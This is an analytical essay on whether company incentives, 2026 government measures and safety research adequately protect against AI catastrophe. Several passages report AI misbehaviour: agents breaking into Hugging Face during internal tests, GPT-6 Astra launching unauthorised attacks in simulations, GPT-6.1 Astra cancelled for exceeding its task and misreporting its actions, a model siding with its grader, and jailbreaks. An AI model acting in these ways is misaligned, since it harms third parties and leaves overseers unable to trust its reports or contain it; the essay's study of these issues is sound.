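*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the best theoretical case that self-interest can lead AI companies to act safely. It models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. If the leader's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Both companies race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the leader does better to wait for safety knowledge to catch up, even if no government forces it to. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

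Two companies can still choose a risk that the public would find appalling. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety. If the yearly risk from racing were constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the companies would be better off racing unless that risk exceeded about 5%. They would therefore accept a 4% yearly risk, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance over ten years. The formula counts only lost profits, so companies that also cared about other people would slow down at a lower level of risk.

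Restraint also depends on what companies know about each other. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that this may not be enough, because if each company has too little trust that its rival is rational, both race until disaster strikes. They do so even though each would stop if it saw the other stop, since that would make stopping safer.

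Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn how capable they are. Their result differs because the teams in their model can't respond to one another's restraint. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but if it could also check that the rival had slowed down, it would have a reason to slow down too.

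Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model these forces. A company in the model accepts a month's delay only if it removes enough risk. Three companies under a common rule would accept the delay for a 0.25% cut in cumulative risk, enough to offset the losses from waiting. A company acting alone counts only its third of the risk it adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75%. The prize for getting ahead adds another 7.5 points, bringing the threshold to 8.25%, about 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

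In Gan's model, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe if the companies race, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule. If one company slows down alone, the chance falls only to 57%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that each company would spend half its computing power on research. Because the 75% is an assumption, the model can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, so competition still adds a lot of risk, though less.

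Gan's model also suggests that better safety research is worth having during a race, though companies will offset some of the benefit by racing harder. Making that research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if no company changed speed. With the companies' response included, the risk falls to 66%, so about three quarters of the benefit remains.

Frontier companies have said that they should not decide these matters alone. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is an odd thing for a company to say if its own incentives are already enough to make AI safe, though a cynic may think it says so to avoid blame.

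### What the companies have done

OpenAI made one of the industry's most specific safety promises in July 2023. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Ten months later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported at the time, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share. The episode shows how weak a voluntary promise can be when the same chips could be training the next product, though it is now old and is little evidence of what OpenAI spends today.

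OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was more mixed. In early August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model Astra, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it paused some work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they made different decisions under similar commercial pressures. Much must therefore have depended on their leaders' judgement.

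On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real.

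The best evidence for the companies is that OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, just before its annual developer conference. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the release was planned for October and that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

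OpenAI gave something up by making this decision, and its safety tests changed what it sold, which is hard to reconcile with the view that companies merely pretend to care. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful, because its agents had broken into another company two months earlier. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a danger were less embarrassing or harder to detect. Jackson praises the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it, since a trailing rival has a strong incentive to release a similar model.

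Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. The researchers say in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

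OpenAI has not published the details that would settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, and three dismissals don't prove that it punishes dissent. But staff can push an employer towards safety only if they can speak up without fear, and the three say that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, one of the incentives in the self-interest argument has weakened at OpenAI.

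Outside evaluators are in a similar position because they usually need a company's permission to get access. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to give evaluators desks in its offices with bank supervision, which he thinks works only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators on much lower pay to end up applying for jobs at the companies they check. Voluntary access can still produce candid findings, as METR's unflattering report on OpenAI shows, but a company may not grant it the next time.

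Anthropic's record is mixed as well. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he admits to many mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. These sacrifices reflect well on Anthropic's leaders, but they are poor evidence for the argument from self-interest, because a company that loses money by being careful is doing more than the market rewards.

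The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has independent experts grade companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute chose the criteria, and someone less worried about extinction would give higher grades. But strict grading doesn't as easily explain why eight companies selling broadly similar technology received overall grades ranging from C+ to D−. Companies can evidently stay in the market with widely different safety practices.

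## Do governments already protect the public's interest in AI?

If companies can stay in business with such different safety standards, it falls to governments to set a minimum. Many accelerationists think governments already do this. Police and intelligence agencies pursue people who misuse AI, courts make companies pay for harm, and elected leaders can step in when something new goes wrong. On this view, donors who fund safety work are paying for something taxpayers already have.

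### The case for relying on existing law

Criminal law can apply to AI without mentioning it. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether the intruder types the commands or has an AI agent do it. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize such cases. Regulators of medicines, cars and banks can also apply their existing rules to AI products in their fields.

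Liability law could fill the gaps without a new regulator. Anyone who suffers harm can sue the developer, and the threat of damages gives developers a reason to take care. Courts can examine harm that has already happened, whereas legislators have to predict it. A start-up can release a model without permission and pays only if the model does damage. Rules also become outdated quickly. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had helped make a House task force's proposals on AI obsolete. The task force had published them less than two years earlier.

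Trump went further on 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more government oversight. He posted that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States has one, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The serious argument behind the boast is that a president can act within hours, see secret intelligence that companies and campaigners can't, and change course when the technology changes. Congress was deadlocked over AI, while Trump's administration had already forced a company to withdraw its best models.

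Existing law handles some dangers poorly, however. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. It applies easily to a criminal who uses an AI agent to hack a bank, but it is much harder to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because nobody at OpenAI told them to.

A civil claim may do better. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over that break-in, under a California law on computer access and fraud. If they win, other developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents. But the law is so unsettled that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a company that can't estimate what it might owe can't easily decide how much to spend on precautions. Even if the law were clear,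 no company could pay for the damage from the largest disasters.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* grants that sector regulators may oversee familiar uses of AI reasonably well. But it points out that none of them would set rules for general-purpose models, which could help with bioweapons, hack autonomously or escape their developers' control.

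### What governments did in 2026

The United States and Britain each have a public institute that tests advanced models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release, and many of their rivals agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The think tank concludes that the government can get what it wants without coercion. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the administration had no authority to demand such tests but could arrange voluntary ones with the tools it already had.

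AISI, the British institute, does similar work. Both institutes can warn a company that its model is dangerous, but neither can stop the release. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when AISI reported that the model had made unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Trump's June order added a second system of tests, for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this system authorises compulsory licensing.

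Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed something very similar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials had previously used export controls on chips, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

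The two sides gave different reasons for the dispute. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could enable a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after less than three weeks.

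OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a wider release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls made such requests hard to refuse. The think tank opposes Trump, but its inference is reasonable, since OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best products overnight.

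After the summer's break-ins, the White House tried self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
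2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

According to the accord, governments may eventually turn these measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility.

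The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

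California and the European Union have passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and protects employees who report such dangers. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents.

### What is binding, and who can check it

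| Measure | Penalty for a company that ignores it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | None in the order | Federal agencies, under an unpublished framework |
| White House accord | None | Auditors whom the company hires |
| Paris Call | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The European Commission |

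Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies have since made it more specific. In early December they agreed to hire auditors, form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, and will aim to hold a first board review by then. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has named an auditor, but will find it harder to tell whether the audit is any good. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit.

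Under the accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do for financial audits. But the law sets the rules for financial accounting, and in the United States a public board inspects the audit firms. The accord's signers will work out the standards among themselves, and the auditors report to the company's own directors. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, act on an uncritical report and still comply with the accord.

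The accord also asks for much that companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading developers already had controls of the kind it describes, and that OpenAI's had failed to isolate its agents in July. Companies including OpenAI had also promised outside testing in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). OpenAI's isolation failure didn't break that promise, which did not commit it to contain its agents, so a firm can keep such promises and still have a serious accident.

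The June order is harder to assess because the administration did not publish the framework it finished in August. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump in September to release the standards and procedures. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Keeping the tests themselves secret may be sensible, since developers could train for a published test of hacking ability. Secrecy about who decides and how a company can appeal is much harder to justify.

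California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both bind companies, but the AI Act is much stronger. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a millionth of that. SB 53 therefore has to work mainly through publicity and employees who speak up. It also lets each developer write its own plan, so a company with low standards can comply by stating them honestly and following them. Under the AI Act, a company with yearly sales of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion, which is enough to change a decision.

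Most of these measures deal mainly with models that companies are about to release or have already released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a 30-day review before release would not have stopped them. The accord does cover training, and SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use. But California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

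### What officials have reason to want

Officials may need to be bound by rules because they don't always put the public's long-term safety first. Politicians have to win elections within a few years, and fast AI development brings investment and jobs before then. Suppose, for illustration, that pressing ahead carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. There is then a 96% chance of no catastrophe in a four-year term, and voters will probably reward the president who pressed ahead. A safer policy would reduce growth, which voters would notice, but most of them would never know if it had prevented a disaster.

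In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Trump said his administration was looking at AI controls but did not want to "come in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). By mid-September he was calling an AI takeover a hoax. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) attributes his enthusiasm for AI to the race with China, the stock market, the building of data centres and his wish for a place in history. None of these motives is disreputable, and an official may reasonably fear that a rival will build dangerous AI first, but they are all reasons to favour speed. A president who believes the danger is a hoax is also poorly placed to be the only protection against it.

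Two weeks later he signed the accord, so his actions have been more cautious than his posts. He has also changed his mind under pressure from both sides. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says he rejected a stronger draft of the June order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the final version as proof that accelerationists were still in charge. A LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, calls the order a loss for them because it kept almost everything in the draft and only shortened the review from 90 days to 30. Both readings are defensible, because the order imposed no duties on developers but set up the processes that a licensing system would need.

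Accelerationists are right to worry that officials can also be too strict. If a model causes a disaster, the official who allowed it will take the blame, but hardly anyone will blame an official for a cure that arrives late. The export-control episode adds politics as another motive. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. It may have acted in good faith on a real danger, but nobody outside the government can tell without a published standard.

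The federal government has also opposed some state protections. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Colorado's law has little to do with catastrophes, but a donor who decides that existing law is enough has to assume it will stay in force.

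### The libertarian objection

Libertarian accelerationists especially should not rely on a strong president, because both the founding text of e/acc and Andreessen's case for markets reject central control. When the administration acted against Anthropic, free-market writers objected. R Street called the action the same preclearance system that the June order had disclaimed. The newsletter post *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* compared it to the Food and Drug Administration suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why.

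These critics did not conclude that existing law was enough. The newsletter post calls for Congress to create a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilians in charge. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. R Street and Americans for Prosperity, another free-market group, signed ARI's letter alongside consumer advocates and safety campaigners, which shows that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree that unwritten rules are a bad way to deal with it.

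A libertarian can avoid the contradiction by trusting courts and general laws instead of officials' discretion. But that position gives up Trump's argument and most of the 2026 measures, and it still has the weaknesses of liability law. It also leaves more work for private funders.

### Who pressed for these measures

Even if all these measures worked well, they would be an argument against safety funding only if governments would have adopted them without that funding. If a town has a fire brigade because its residents campaigned for one, the brigade's existence doesn't show that the campaign was unnecessary.

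Safety groups did much to bring about the two laws. SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit funded largely by donations, co-sponsored SB 1047, and other advocacy groups, including Encode, co-sponsored SB 53. The safety plans that SB 53 requires are modelled on the companies' own policies on dangerous capabilities. The first of those policies drew on advice from METR, a donor-funded group then called ARC Evals. In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, which the Commission's first draft had left out.

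The testing institutes also hired from the AI safety field. In 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had founded the non-profit in which METR began, as its head of AI safety. Donors had supported that work for years before any government had a testing institute.

The federal measures of 2026 give accelerationists better support. The June order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos had strong hacking abilities, and security agencies would probably have reacted to that regardless of who funded safety research. The accord followed break-ins at real companies, and the victims would have complained in any case. Governments do respond to visible dangers without prompting from donors. But in both cases they responded only after the ability or the accident had appeared, which is soon enough for a break-in but would be too late for a catastrophe.

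An accelerationist could accept all this and reply that the funding has achieved its purpose, so donors can now stop. But officials can enforce only what somebody knows how to measure. An auditor OpenAI hires this month can confirm that the company has switched on its monitoring software. The accord also calls for the companies to monitor their models' alignment. To check that, the auditor would have to distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that behaves well because it expects to be graded. Researchers have only begun to work out how to do that, and passing a law won't give auditors a method.

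## Does work done in the name of safety benefit humanity by default?

Auditors need better methods, but not every project with "safety" in its title is worth funding. A donor who asks only whether a proposal concerns AI safety assumes that such work does good by default. Accelerationists reject that assumption because they think safety techniques give censors and officials control of AI. Some safety researchers reject it because they think their own field has helped AI advance faster by making it more useful.

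### Training from human feedback

The example they argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that helped turn language models into assistants. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because many web pages list them. RLHF changes this in three steps. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*, such that

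*P*(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])).

If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The training software then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The method appealed to safety researchers because nobody has to write down what good behaviour is. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to train simulated agents, including one that learned to do a backflip. People can recognise a good backflip even though it is hard to write a formula for one, and they had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. Amodei then helped OpenAI enlarge its early language models, partly because he wanted a model good enough to discuss human values with.

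RLHF also made much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. ChatGPT came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

Christiano later defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on LessWrong. One critic in the discussion credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guesses that ChatGPT drew an extra $10 billion into AI research. Christiano thinks the free, convenient chat window mattered more, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well as RLHF. The critic replies that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, seemed unfit to sell.

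Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed this might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that the whole ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money sped up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, but even five times Christiano's two weeks is only ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had a far larger effect on the race between companies. All of these figures are guesses, and Christiano was defending his own work.

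An accelerationist has no reason to count those weeks as harm. If AI will prevent most deaths, gaining them is among the best things safety research has done. The objection works only for people who think faster AI is dangerous, and they also have to ask what would have happened without the research. Companies wanted chatbots that did what users asked, so somebody would probably have developed RLHF or a substitute before long. In that case, the early work had less effect, good or bad, than its inventors hoped or its critics fear.

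### Safety as a label

Work that would have happened anyway can still attract safety money if someone calls it safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how easily this could happen. They use the term to mean passing off ordinary capability improvements as safety progress.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and calculated the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. They used this combination, which accounted for 71% of the variation, as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each of various safety tests, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

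| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

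Tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 68% with one another, so TruthfulQA behaved like another test of general ability. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and call the result a safety advance. Around half of the safety tests had this problem, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones, because the choice of formula could matter more than the topic. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while another had only a 20% correlation.

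A property that correlates highly with capability can still matter, as truthfulness does. The correlation suggests that the next model will probably be more truthful without a donor's help, although this is uncertain because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

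In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with the models' reasoning ability than with their results on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

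### False confidence

A mislabelled grant wastes money, but a bad test can also lead a company to release a dangerous model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and identifies the unsafe ones. The test's main score gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

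Models also ranked differently on different tests. Of 18 models evaluated on three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B did best at not carrying out harmful tasks, perhaps partly because it was too weak to finish them. But it wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records on R-Judge, the worst result of the 18. Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This is evidence against any general rule that alignment improves with capability, though the sample was small.

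*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks with fixed triggers. Only 36 distinguished minor harms from severe ones. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests could be safer than one that refuses 95%, or much more dangerous if the 1% it answers are requests for help with a pandemic virus.

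RLHF can produce false confidence too, because it rewards answers that look good to the people judging them. Critics worry that it hides faults instead of removing them. Christiano replies that researchers can still study those faults in models trained without RLHF. That addresses the problem for research, but customers may still take a polite answer as a sign of good aims.

### Can safety research raise the danger?

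Some people in the safety movement argue that safety research can make a catastrophe more likely. *When is AI safety research harmful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers why a company might not release a dangerous AI. The AI might fail too often to sell, as a cleaning robot would if it occasionally killed a baby, or its makers might fear for their own lives. Safety research could fix the everyday failures, or reduce the makers' own risk to a level they would accept even though everyone else had far more to lose. It could also lead the makers to underestimate the danger.

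The total risk is the chance of release multiplied by the chance of catastrophe after release. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 10% chance of releasing a system that would be 50% likely to cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 5%. If safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe after release to 10%, but the company is now 90% likely to release the system, the total risk rises to 9%.

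The argument is valid, but it depends on fear or failure holding the company back. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research cuts the total risk from 50% to 10%. Companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they have released many models with known faults. The argument is most worrying for research that fixes visible faults and leaves hidden ones, because companies hold back a release over the faults they can see.

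Another argument concerns time. Researchers often defend a project by saying that it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. *A note about differential technological development* rejects this defence with a simple model:

1. Aligning human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of work.
2. Many people can do 900 of them side by side, in pieces that take five years each.
3. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people join in.

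If the AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time for the remaining work, even if the project completes all 900 years of the work that people can divide among themselves.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the third premise, and nobody knows whether alignment contains problems like that. Researchers may also solve such problems faster if they can experiment on real models. A commenter on the post argues more broadly that most of the ways research might help haven't happened yet, so researchers can reach whatever conclusion they like and will tend to decide that their own work is good.

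Some safety advocates who want more regulation argue from competition instead:

1. Companies with better AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their models for research.
2. Careful companies progress more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful companies adopt more of what safety researchers recommend.

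Research without rules therefore slows the careful companies and lets the reckless ones take the lead. The second premise is the weakest. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy on dangerous capabilities, and it still makes some of the most capable models. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* argues that alignment research helps a company compete because it can make models more capable as well as safer. A version of the post appears on the website of AE Studio, which has an interest in such work. If the post is right, adopting the research could put careful companies ahead.

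Accelerationists can't use this argument to oppose safety funding in general, because its conclusion is that donors should fund more lobbying and policy work, the kind of spending accelerationists like least.

### Why researchers want the newest models

Defenders of research on advanced models say it can't wait. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems close to the dangerous ones, because researchers can study some faults only once they appear. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 supports him, since researchers who had tested only the early version would have badly underestimated how strongly the late one sided with the grader.

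This is a good reason to give researchers access to models that companies are training anyway, but a much weaker reason to train a more powerful model to study it. Amodei made a related argument at OpenAI before GPT-3. He said the company should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, rivals saw what to build, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into large language models.

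Defenders also argue that people will make full use of AI only if they can control it. A hospital can't hand prescriptions to a system that sometimes invents doses, however capable it is. On this view, RLHF's commercial success was a benefit, and an accelerationist should be glad that safety researchers worked on it. But hospitals will pay for reliable systems, so companies already have a reason to build them, which weakens the case for donating to this work.

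### Tools for censors

Accelerationists complain more about who controls AI than about how fast it develops. Andreessen accused "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" of trying to impose its views on AI (Fortune, 2023). He later called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. If people get most of their information from a few AI systems, whoever trains those systems can choose what to withhold from millions of people.

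Two alignment researchers largely agree with him about the tools. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit* that a method for making a model refuse to explain bomb-making can equally well make it refuse to discuss a massacre that a government wants people to forget. A developer can filter the training data, reward preferred opinions, or add hidden instructions and filters when the model is in use.

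Governments and companies already shape what AI models say to suit their own views. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk announced that he would fix answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. He apparently did this by changing its hidden instructions, and after some of these changes Grok praised Hitler.

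Some safety research does have this drawback, especially new methods that are hard to evade. Users can often get round a model's restrictions with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that jailbreaks are insurance for freedom, like the software that lets people in repressive countries reach blocked websites. A perfect defence against jailbreaks would stop both terrorists and dissidents from using them.

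But censors would keep their existing methods even if donations ended. Chinese developers already use them, and a government can ban a foreign model. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping alignment research because models without safeguards would make crime and terrorism easier. They want independent audits, competition between models, and better tests for political bias and suppressed information. Donors could pay for such tests, which would help users catch the manipulation that Andreessen fears.

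Safeguards can also hinder a government. Gregory recounts in *From oversight to coercion* that the dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons led the Trump administration to declare the company a supply chain risk in March 2026.

### A test for a safety project

A donor can allow for these failures by estimating three things about a project. Let *B* be the harm it would prevent. Let *C* be the harm it would do, by speeding up dangerous capabilities or by helping a censor. Let *a* be the chance that a company would have done the same work just as soon. If *v* is again the good that the money would do elsewhere, the project is worth funding when

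(1 − *a*) × (*B* − *C*) > *v*.

An accelerationist will give a lower *C* to work that speeds up AI, and may count the speed as a benefit. But *a* tends to be higher for techniques that are more useful to customers, and a higher *a* reduces the value of the grant whether speeding up AI is good or bad.

Suppose two teams each request $5 million. The first wants to use better human feedback to raise models' scores on TruthfulQA. The second wants to remove knowledge useful for bioweapons from models that anyone can download, without making them worse at ordinary biology. In this example, each project would prevent $40 million of harm and cause $10 million of harm, both invented estimates. The TruthfulQA project would cause harm mostly by speeding up capabilities, and the bioweapons project mostly by helping censors, who could use the same method to remove knowledge of history.

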